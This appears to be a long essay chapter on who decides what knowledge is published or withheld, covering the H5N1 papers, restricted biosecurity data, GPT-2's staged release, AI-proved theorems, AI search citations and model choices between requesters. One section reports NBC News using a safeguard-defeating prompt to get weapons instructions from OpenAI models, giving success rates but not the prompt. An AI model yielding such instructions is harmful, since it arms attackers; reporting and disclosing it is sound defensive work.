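The new checks changed little at first. In two months, PNAS flagged 20 submissions, under 1% of the total, and published all of them unaltered. The American Society for Microbiology had worried about only two of the 14,000 papers submitted to its journals in 2001 and 2002, and published both with minor changes. Dangerous papers may have been rare, or editors may have been unable to recognise them. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, suspected the second, because he said that even after 50 years of study he could not judge which papers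 were dangerous.

### The bird flu papers

The first big test came in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and in December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

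The board wanted responsible scientists to get the missing details privately, but in February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that nobody could set up a system for this quickly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that US and Dutch export rules were one obstacle. The remaining options were to publish everything or to keep the details from flu researchers too. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* recounts that the WHO advised full publication.

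At the end of March the board met again, read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It unanimously backed Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on.

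The minority read the same manuscript and thought Fouchier's viruses did appear to be both. They also doubted the benefits would come soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The vote depended mostly on a question of fact, and 18 experts who had heard from the researchers in person still disagreed on the answer. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, alleged in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. He also wrote that Fouchier had told the board about a further mutation that was not in the manuscript. The board advised leaving out any additional information that would let someone build a virus with both properties, advice that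 may have referred to the same finding.

The board could only advise. The US health secretary accepted its recommendations on 20 April, as NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records, and the journals published the papers in May and June. Both teams had finished their experiments before anyone outside the laboratories debated the risk. The board concluded that somebody should identify such problems early in a project. It also called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who legitimately need them.

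### The Microsoft paper and its restricted data

*Science* accepted an arrangement of that kind in October 2025, for a paper led by researchers at Microsoft. They had found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software used by DNA manufacturers often failed to recognise them. They discovered the problem in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. The Tech (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them at the workshop that they probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

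The researchers went beyond this informal advice. They worked confidentially with manufacturers and biosecurity organisations for ten months to improve the screening, and published only once the improvements were in wide use. They followed the practice in computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep it quiet until there is a fix.

That still left the question of what to print. The researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity groups, some of which wanted full openness and some restraint. The published paper describes the problem and the remedy, while the sensitive data and code are with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the arrangement works:

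- A scientist who wants the material gives IBBIS her name, affiliation and intended use.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate researcher doing relevant work.
- The material is in several tiers according to hazard, from low-risk summaries to the full software.
- Before receiving anything, she signs an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose it.
- IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

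To the researchers' knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before. The system fixes the main failure of 2012, when the details could be shared only by publishing them. It also means that the people with the most at stake don't decide who gets access. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* notes that a third party decides who has a legitimate reason to see the data. A rival who doubts the result therefore doesn't need the original researchers' permission to check it. She may still have trouble publishing her findings if her evidence is in material she has promised not to disclose. Microsoft's account describes no appeal for applicants the committee rejects.

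Funding is another limit. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity, but a university laboratory could hardly do that for each sensitive paper. At an April 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that small groups lack the resources for managed access in general, so governments would have to help pay.

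At the same workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, which worked with Microsoft on the project, said that reviewers of an earlier report on the work had widely differing opinions, which mostly reflected how much risk each could tolerate. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. In effect each reviewer had a veto, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes the protein model ESM3, said that his reviewers had agreed without much trouble, perhaps because the company had asked them to consider only concrete, immediate risks.

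### What journals and preprint servers check now

Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, is fairly typical of large publishers today. Its editors may take expert advice and send a paper for a separate review of its dual-use risk. They decline papers whose risks outweigh their benefits, and can correct, retract or remove papers after publication. Removal is a weak remedy, since readers may have kept copies. Springer expects to refuse an otherwise acceptable paper on these grounds "only very rarely".

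Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have much less time. bioRxiv (2022), the main server for biology, explained that its staff first check whether a submission is complete and within scope. A volunteer scientist then considers whether it is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. The whole process usually takes one or two days, and about 5% of submissions fail for one reason or another. The harm that bioRxiv gives as an example is a paper that might mislead or frighten people, such as one disputing that tobacco causes cancer. Its sister server for medicine, medRxiv, explicitly includes dual-use research of concern among the things it looks for. (bioRxiv also declines stand-alone laboratory protocols. It does so because it exists to publish new data, but the rule happens to exclude the format that a would-be attacker might find most convenient.)

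Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much potentially dual-use research gets past gatekeepers. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from official control lists, which left 2,361. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the latest 1,000 of these for signs of dual-use content and flagged 232. If the other 1,361 were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 1% of all the preprints, roughly the share that PNAS flagged in 2003.

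The figure is unreliable because nobody checked the flags by hand on a large scale, and a second model the team used gave the screened preprints an average score only about a sixth as high. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a flagged abstract may also contain nothing that would help an attacker. Their finding is more useful as a list of papers to re-examine than as a count of dangerous ones. Their criticism of policy is more persuasive. They write that journals and preprint servers, including bioRxiv, have not meaningfully updated their dual-use rules since generative AI arrived, and that the official frameworks are built around particular pathogens, so a newly designed protein can fall outside them.

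Editors can block only the work people submit to them. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the National Academies workshop, pointed out that many developers of biological AI models don't care about publications and post their models and results on their own websites. People who get a hazardous answer from a chatbot have even less reason to send it to a journal. As for work that is submitted, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review depends on human referees and cannot absorb plausible manuscripts produced at machine scale. Overloaded referees will miss errors, and presumably hazards too.

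### Academics and the release of GPT-2

Academics decide what to publish long before an editor sees it. They answer to their colleagues, their funders and their universities, whose committees may review risky experiments. AI research has had little review of this kind. Researchers usually put their software online with the paper so that others can test it, and conferences judge the paper on scientific merit. People therefore treat powerful systems as scientific findings rather than as potentially hazardous machines, which gives the systems what Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity" when they leave the laboratory.

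OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019. It had built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and intended the pauses to give people time to study each version. The release was the first large test of whether AI researchers would accept limits on publication.

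Many did not. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and others set out to build the model themselves. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the model and would release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he changed his mind, mainly because he did not want to set a precedent of undermining a developer that was trying to be careful. He later co-founded Conjecture, the start-up with the internal secrecy policy. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own full-sized version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

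Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 for his study of this and later experiments. He found that a staged release depends on coordination. OpenAI could delay its own model, but the delay lasted only as long as everyone else with the money and skill to replicate it also held back, and free computing time from cloud companies meant that even students could afford to try. Leahy was persuaded to hold back, but the Brown students went ahead, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Shevlane concludes more broadly that such restrictions are insecure under the way science is now organised, since researchers have no authority over one another and earn their reputations by publishing.

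It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but the danger may have been small all along, or the warning may have helped people prepare. The episode had a more lasting effect on how OpenAI released its models. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let people use it only through an interface. It then needed other researchers to cooperate only if they could build an equal model, which took much more money than matching GPT-2 had in 2019.

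### Proofs published without referees

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's models were producing results that would once have come from university departments. On 18 October they found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, as it recounted in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 24 November it released a proof of exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers must grow with their size, and another that does much the same for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. Parts of both proofs were machine-checked.

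Referees in mathematics often need many months to check a long proof, and they sometimes miss mistakes. Lean checks proofs faster and more reliably, so OpenAI did not need to wait for a journal to learn whether its theorems were true. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

Lean has no bearing on whether to release a proof. A theorem about waves is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the omission did no harm in these cases. But suppose a model found a quick way to factor very large numbers. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages depends on this being impractical, and Lean would certify the method like any other. The company that found it would have to decide whether to publish, to warn banks and software makers first, or to say nothing.

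A lone mathematician would face the same decision, and mathematics journals don't usually ask referees about misuse. Cryptography is a partial exception. In the early 1980s the US National Security Agency ran a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers before publication. The scheme could work because relatively few people wrote such papers, and each had a colleague or two who knew about the work in advance. A company whose models settle several famous problems within weeks, by contrast, can keep all of its results to itself until it chooses to announce them.

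The releases drew criticism as well as admiration. In November the Hindustan Times ran a piece headlined *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians' best argument against valuing proofs merely as finished products dates from much earlier. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to help people understand mathematics, and that counting theorems misses the point. He had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved so many results about foliations, a way of slicing up geometric spaces, that other people left the subject, thinking he was finishing it off. They had wanted understanding more than answers, and his write-ups gave outsiders little of it. A company that publishes proofs faster than people can understand them could drive mathematicians out of many more fields.

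Academics still review some of the work, but only after its release, when their judgement can no longer affect whether or when it comes out. For example, outside researchers have since re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices.

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so if a model proposes that a mutation makes a virus more dangerous, someone has to test the claim with an experiment that may itself be hazardous. Jimenez and colleagues want limits on what AI systems with access to biology and chemistry tools can do, tests before the systems are deployed, and explicit authorisation before the systems start a physical experiment. These checks would come before the finding exists. In 2012 the NSABB wanted checks at roughly the same stage.

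### Journalists and the hydrogen bomb

Journalists check whether a story is true and whether the public ought to know it. A reporter answers to an editor, and the editor answers to the owner, the readers and sometimes a court. US courts very rarely order a newspaper in advance not to print something. The best-known exception involving dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive*.

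In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced his account together from published material and interviews, partly to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified them. The Act does not require the data to have come from the government. On this reading, known as the "born secret" doctrine, an idea about bomb design is secret from the moment anyone has it, even a private citizen working from library books.

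Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban in March, after the magazine refused his proposal that a panel of mediators look for wording both sides could accept. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country that was trying to build a bomb. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Estimates about AI answers are so unstable because they involve the same weighing of a small chance of enormous harm.

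The ban lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

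Read literally, the Act would cover a model's answers too. If a chatbot worked out part of a weapon's design from public physics, much as Morland did, the result would be restricted data as soon as it appeared on the user's screen. This would be difficult to enforce, because the Act punishes people and companies that pass on such data intending to harm the country or having reason to believe it will be harmed. A model has no intentions that a court would recognise, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company knew what its model was giving out.

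An order like Warren's would be even harder to write for a chatbot. Warren had a finished article in front of him, but this order would have to cover answers that nobody has seen yet, and the company could not tell which ones to block without knowing what is secret. This may be why the government has preferred to help. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had developed a classifier for nuclear questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff know which information is secret. Neither method would reach an open-weight model on somebody's own computer. The doctrine also applies only to nuclear matters, and no comparable American law makes a discovery about a virus secret from the moment it is made.

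### Reporting on dangerous answers

Journalists have also begun to test whether chatbots will provide dangerous information. In October 2025 NBC News reported that it had got several OpenAI models to produce instructions for making weapons, including chemical and biological ones, by adding a prompt that defeated their safeguards. The prompt worked about half the time on one of the smaller models available in ChatGPT and in 243 of 250 attempts on two open-weight models, while the flagship GPT-5 refused every time in a smaller test. NBC told OpenAI what it had found. It published the success rates but not the prompt or the instructions.

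This was a sensible choice of what to publish and what to withhold. Readers learned which models were weak and how weak they were, and OpenAI got what it needed to repair them. Attackers learned that the safeguards could be bypassed, which is a small attention hazard, but they would still have had to find the method themselves. However, readers must trust the newsroom's judgement of how dangerous the answers were. Outside experts can examine the answers in confidence, as referees do with a paper, although the newsroom chooses the experts.

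A reporter who withholds a source's secret can keep it out of circulation, at least for a while. If the source is a chatbot, other people can get the same answer by asking, so withholding it protects nobody unless the company also fixes the fault that let the chatbot give it. Telling the company before publishing therefore matters more than it would with a leaked document. It does little for open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

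### How the gates compare

| Gatekeeper | What outsiders can see | Reasons given | How to challenge a decision | Legal liability for dangerous true information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editor | The published policy, but seldom individual rejections | Usually a letter to the author, often with referees' reports | Appeal to the journal or submit elsewhere | Rare |
| Academic or research laboratory | Little, unless the researchers announce that they are holding something back | Whatever the researchers choose to give | Persuade them, or repeat the work | Rare, apart from secrecy and export laws |
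| News editor | The story, and any note about what it omits | Sometimes a sentence to readers | Take the story to another outlet | Rare, apart from secrecy laws |
| AI company | Usually a refusal or a notice, and some reports on its safeguards | Often a general category such as biosecurity | Report a mistaken block, in some programmes, or try another model | Unsettled |

None of these gatekeepers is very transparent. Hardly anyone outside a journal hears about a paper it rejected as too dangerous, and the public learned about the H5N1 dispute largely because the American government had become involved. Navaie's protocol for AI safety research, with its named reviewers and public log of restrictions, would be more transparent than ordinary practice in any of the three professions.

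An editor's reasons are much better than an AI company's in that they concern a particular paper and the author can answer them. The NSABB's majority and minority both explained themselves in writing, so a virologist could see exactly where they disagreed. Someone whose question about mitochondria triggers a biology filter learns only that the filter covers biology. When Anthropic weakened some of Fable 5's answers about AI development, the model did not tell users that the topic was restricted.

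The difference matters most on appeal. A rejected author still has her findings, so she can show them to a colleague, point out that they are harmless and try a second journal. A user who gets a refusal doesn't have the answer, so she can argue only about her question and herself, and cannot easily show that the answer would have been safe to give. Companies could make up for this by having someone who can see the withheld answer review disputed refusals, as Anthropic's staff may be able to do when verified security researchers report a mistaken block. Doing this for hundreds of millions of ordinary users would be expensive, but a company could review a sample and publish how often the refusals were wrong.

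American courts rarely hold publishers liable for what readers do with information, even when it is false. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide owed nothing to two people who had relied on it and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. In 1997 another appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue Paladin Press over a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and few publishers would make that concession.

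It is less clear that AI companies can rely on the same protection. Character.AI was sued over the death of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot, and argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage of the case. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the point, and the case concerned emotional harm, not hazardous knowledge. Still, a company's lawyers can much more easily imagine a lawsuit over a dangerous answer than one over a refusal to explain virology to a student.

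## Whether unrestricted access removes gatekeepers or moves them

Someone who distrusts both editors and AI companies may want neither to decide what people can learn. A common reply is that removing them would only hand the decision to somebody else. There is more material than anyone can read, so when one gatekeeper loses control, another person or system has to do the selecting, often one that readers are less aware of.

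People can't read everything. The claim that lifting access restrictions moves selection somewhere less visible is harder to establish, because it depends on who selects afterwards and how much of the selection readers can see.

### From kitchens to newsrooms

The psychologist Kurt Lewin developed the idea of a gatekeeper in the 1940s by studying family meals. In 1942 his field staff interviewed housewives in a Midwestern town to find out why people ate what they ate. Once food reached the table, someone usually ate it, so Lewin asked how it got there. It came through channels such as shops and gardens, and at each stage somebody decided whether it went further. Wives controlled every channel except gardening, where husbands also took part.

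Lewin thought the same analysis would apply to news, goods and people seeking jobs. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, a collection of his papers, he recommended finding out which other channels open when one is blocked, since families who can't easily cook at home may eat in restaurants. He also recommended identifying the gatekeeper before trying to influence them. Lewin distinguished gates run by "impartial rules" from gates run by people. A search engine blurs this distinction, because it applies the same rules to every page but a company wrote the rules and can change them.

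In *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, White (1964) applied the idea of gatekeeping to a newspaper editor he called Mr. Gates, who chose national and international stories for a Midwestern morning paper. For one week in February 1949, the editor kept every dispatch he rejected and wrote his reasons on them after each shift. He used 1,297 of the about 12,400 column inches he received, roughly a tenth.

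White emphasised how subjective the choices were. Mr. Gates rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and marked 16 others "Propaganda". But White's figures also support a less personal explanation. Of the roughly 1,330 reasons Mr. Gates gave, 423 were judgements that a story was not worth reporting, while 640 mostly concerned a lack of space. With so little space, even a perfectly fair editor would have thrown away nine-tenths of the copy.

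Online, there is no single editor to study. Karine Barzilai-Nahon's 2008 theory of network gatekeeping gives more attention to the people subject to gatekeeping, including whether they have alternatives. Notes on one of her talks, published on the blog snurb.info (2009), report her view that internet users sometimes act as gatekeepers and sometimes receive what others have selected. Wallace (2017) argues that gatekeeping theory has to change because algorithms and platforms now help determine which news reaches people.

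### AI summaries that choose the sources

AI systems now do some of the gatekeeping that Mr. Gates did. Şimşek reports in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* that by December 2025, about 24% of the general population and 40% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI search tools each week. People were nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source when Google did not show an AI summary above its results, so many readers see only the summary.

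A source can drop out of an AI-generated summary at several points. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) separates discovery, access, extraction and presentation. The system may fail to find an article, fail to open it, extract nothing from it, or extract information but omit it from the answer.

*Robo-Reporters* (2026) measured some of this by giving reporting tasks to AI agents. Claude consulted an average of 15 sources per task and cited 4.2. It cited 64% of the high-authority sources it consulted, 42% of general news sources and 18% of personal blogs. Claude kept a larger share than Mr. Gates did, but it had already picked those 15 sources from the whole web. The researchers could count the sources Claude rejected only because its software kept a record of them. The other three systems in the test kept no such record, so their rejected sources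 could not be counted.

The references listed under an answer may not reveal the selection either. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Google's AI summaries sometimes listed social platforms as sources but used little of their content. The summaries also gave sources with a negative tone 13.8 percentage points less coverage than expected. The difference for OpenAI's search tool was not statistically significant.

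*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations of news outlets with web traffic to them, using ownership records for 9,761 outlets. It measured concentration by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding the results, so four equal owners would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. By this measure, AI citations were 1.11 to 1.79 times as concentrated among owners as traffic was, depending on the AI system.

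In the countries with the best data, the typical news market was as concentrated as one with about six equal owners. If its readers followed the AI systems' citations, it would be as concentrated as one with roughly three to five equal owners. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Carragher did not measure how citations change traffic over time.

Different systems cite different sources. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 96% of the source domains cited by the Chinese system Qwen had Chinese titles, while 76% of those cited by ChatGPT had English ones. A reader who uses both will see more than one who uses either alone, but each system still repeatedly cited a small set of sites.

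Summaries can also improve on what people would otherwise read. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles. The articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in the summaries, and the summaries were less politically biased than the originals. However, the study measured how well browsers summarised articles that someone had already chosen. Even if those summaries were perfect, a search tool could still send everyone to the same few newspapers.

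### Whoever pays for publication

The Budapest campaign for open access mainly aimed to abolish charges for readers. Many journals did so by charging authors instead. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) describes the resulting research as possibly free to read but costly to disseminate. Authors who cannot pay, many of them in poorer countries, may be unable to publish in the journals their colleagues respect, whatever the quality of their work.

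This fits the claim that gates become less visible when they move. A reader who meets a paywall knows the article exists, but when an author can't afford the fee, readers don't learn that the journal might have published her work. The new gate is weaker in one respect, because she can usually post the paper on a preprint server for free. The fee therefore affects prestige and attention more than availability.

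Authors don't have to bear the cost either. AlDahoul and colleagues point to publishing networks such as SciELO and Redalyc in Latin America, which show that public money and non-commercial management can support journals that charge neither authors nor readers. Someone still decides which journals get the money, but an author's ability to pay no longer matters.

### The people who check a flood of output

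When AI makes writing cheap, the scarce resource is the attention of people who can tell whether the writing is correct. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what they would do. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or check it and use it only if it is correct. Let ρ be the author's reputation, meaning the probability that her paper is correct. Let V be the value of using a correct paper, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. The expected payoffs are:

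- ignore: 0
- check: ρV − c
- trust: ρV − (1 − ρ)D

Checking is therefore better than ignoring when ρ is above c/V, and better than trusting when ρ is below 1 − c/D. The table shows what happens as the burden of checking, c, rises, using Kuhle's illustrative values of V = 1 and D = 2.

| Cost of checking | Readers ignore authors with a reputation below | Readers trust authors with a reputation of at least |
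|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 67% |

When papers become easier to write, readers have less time to check each one because more papers compete for the same hours of attention. Readers check almost every author at first, but eventually they check almost none, ignoring newcomers and believing established authors. This can happen without any editor deciding to exclude newcomers.

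Kuhle's paper presents a mathematical model and no new data, but it cites a 2022 experiment in which referees judged the same paper under different names. Rejection was recommended by 23% of referees when the paper carried only a Nobel laureate's name, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it carried only a junior co-author's name. Reputation affected the referees, but the experiment did not test whether a large increase in papers strengthens this effect.

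Under the same model, if AI reduces the work of checking faster than the work of writing, readers will check more authors, including unknown ones. Mathematics may be going this way, since Lean can verify a stranger's proof as easily as a famous professor's.

Readers who can't keep up with the literature may ask an AI system to summarise it, but some of the papers may only repeat the AI's answer. Suppose a share s of all papers does this, and the rest are carefully written and right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the summary gives the majority view. If the AI's answer is wrong, the share of correct papers is 0.8 × (1 − s), which is above half only if s is below 37.5%. Above that level, everyone who relies on the summary gets the same wrong answer.

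An AI referee makes this worse if it tends to reject papers that disagree with it. If it accepts only half of those papers, the threshold falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when no author has copied it. Real summaries don't simply count votes, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

Kuhle's remedy is to have AI summaries draw on unrefereed preprints. This suggests that removing a gatekeeper can help even if some selection remains, because the pool would include the dissenting papers. But preprint servers are also under pressure from AI-generated submissions. In October 2025, after a surge of them, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review.

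### The owners of computing power

Supporters of open-weight models hope to free people from the companies that run closed ones. In 2024 David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Nature* that many supposedly open AI systems are closed in practice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up their conclusion that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. If a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, and only that developer has the computers to train it, other people can use the model but cannot make one like it.

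Using the weights also takes resources. Tan and Vincent (2025) call them "inert" and say that, without further work, only a small elite with money, computing power and engineers can use them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that whoever controls large-scale computing influences who can build and evaluate AI systems.

Figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) give this some support. Closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. But people may have chosen closed models because they were better or more convenient. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 open-weight models and the organisations making them have grown in number faster than their closed equivalents. In one marketplace, the balance between open and closed models shifted with price and capability,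 which suggests that the two compete.

The group with access also now seems larger than Tan and Vincent's "small elite". Many companies host open-weight models and charge for each answer, so a user doesn't need her own data centre. In the earlier test about human DNA, one such answer cost five cents. Hosts can add their own filters, but a user can switch to another host or run a smaller model at home.

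The critique is strongest for future models, because a company with enough computing power decides what to train next and whether to publish it, and everyone else depends on that decision. The company has much less control over a model it has already published. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the labels "open" and "closed" are too crude because different parties control different components of an AI system. Opening some components can help outsiders scrutinise AI or help large companies strengthen their position.

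### Language models in the role of a professor

AI models may also come to decide individual requests for knowledge. AlDahoul and colleagues told five models to act as a professor who receives emails asking for a paywalled article, a nonpublic dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot study, each model considered one request at a time and approved every one. The researchers then made each model choose which of two people to help.

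In each prompt, one person came from the Global North and the other from the Global South, broadly the world's richer and poorer countries. The published list the team used puts some rich countries, including Qatar and Singapore, in the South. Both people had the same academic rank, from undergraduate to tenured professor. The team used all 2,560 pairings of 32 northern and 80 southern countries, in both orders, for every rank and resource, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

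| Model | Chose the southern requester, on average | When listed second (median) | When listed first (median) | Estimate if both countries were equally rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 73.5% | 92.3% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 68.2% | 81.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 4.6% | 51.9% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 11–13% |

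The three large models mostly favoured poorer countries. If one southern country was ten times as rich as another, its researchers had about a tenth the odds of being chosen. The two small open-weight models favoured the North regardless of income. All five were more likely to pick whoever came first in the prompt, and this effect was very large for Llama.

In a second study, each prompt described requests from four people from the same country, each with a different academic rank. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same for articles and datasets, but preferred the tenured professor when the request was for a CV. The models almost never chose the undergraduate unless the prompt listed that person first. The comparison was not quite fair, because the prompts gave only the undergraduate and the PhD candidate a reason for asking.

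Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of the prompts about nationality, usually explaining that choosing on that basis would be discriminatory. It chose in nearly all the others. The models wrote the reasons for their decisions after choosing, so those reasons may not reflect how they chose.

A real professor can send the same article to both people, so the pilot's result is probably more realistic for ordinary email. The forced choice shows what a model does when it can help only one of two people and knows almost nothing else about them. That could matter for something scarce, such as a place on a programme or an hour of a scientist's time. But a real application would contain much more information, and nobody has tested whether the models would still give weight to nationality. The study used only English prompts, with one template for each resource. The large models differed from the small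 ones in both size and safety training, so it is unclear from the study why they behaved differently.

Human gatekeepers are no more neutral. In an earlier experiment that the study drew on, researchers sent real emails requesting a paywalled article, and senders with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive it than those with German names. A professor who let an AI assistant answer her email might replace one bias with its opposite, or with a version of the same one, depending on the model. AlDahoul and colleagues note that small models like Llama and Gemma can run on a laptop or phone, so they are natural candidates for this job. The professor would have handed over the decision without knowing what rule the model followed, or that the order of her inbox could affect the result.

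### Prohibition and selection

All this evidence concerns selection, or deciding what people see or notice first. A company that refuses to answer a question is attempting prohibition, or making information unobtainable. The claim that unrestricted access only moves gatekeepers is much less convincing for prohibition.

Suppose a search engine ranks a virology paper 400th. A researcher who knows the title can still find the paper within a minute by searching for it. If every journal and preprint server has refused the paper, no search will find it. Lifting that prohibition lets her find the paper even if search engines rank it badly, and she doesn't need anyone to select material for her because she already knows what she wants.

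An attacker with a definite aim will look beyond the first page of search results, so a low ranking mostly keeps dangerous information from people who were not looking very hard. If a company stopped refusing questions about toxins, its model would still select which sources to use in its answers, but that selection would be poor protection against someone who kept asking. People who defend a safety restriction therefore have to show that this particular restriction prevents harm, not just argue that somebody will always select what information people see.

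The two kinds of gatekeeping do overlap. A reader can get around a bad selection only if she suspects that something is missing, and Mr. Gates's readers could not ask for stories they had never heard of. A refusal may only delay a user who can turn to another model. The effect of either kind depends on how much effort it takes to get around and whether people know it is there. A user who is refused at least knows that something is being withheld, while the reader of an incomplete summary usually does not.

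### When a new gate is better

Readers may be better off even when a gate only moves. Mr. Gates was the only wire editor at a newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000. Someone who distrusts an AI summary today can ask a different system, read the sources or search for herself. A new gate is an improvement if people have more alternatives than before, can see how it works and can challenge it.

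There are fewer independent alternatives than there are AI systems. Kuhle cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, which found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two newspapers with different owners and reporters might well be more independent of each other.

Gatekeeping can become easier or harder to see when it moves to AI systems. White needed a cooperative editor and a week of tedious notes to learn what one newspaper left out. Carragher could compare citations across dozens of countries because AI systems list many of their sources. Companies could make gatekeeping more visible by also recording which sources their systems consulted and rejected, as the software did for Claude in the reporting test.

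Challenges are easiest for people who know that something has gone wrong. Şimşek recounts that Apple suspended its AI-generated news alerts after the BBC complained about false alerts that carried its name. The BBC had a clear mistake to point to and was too prominent to ignore. A small local paper that never appears in a summary has neither advantage, and may not know that the system evaluated it as a source.

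### Companies as the new gatekeepers

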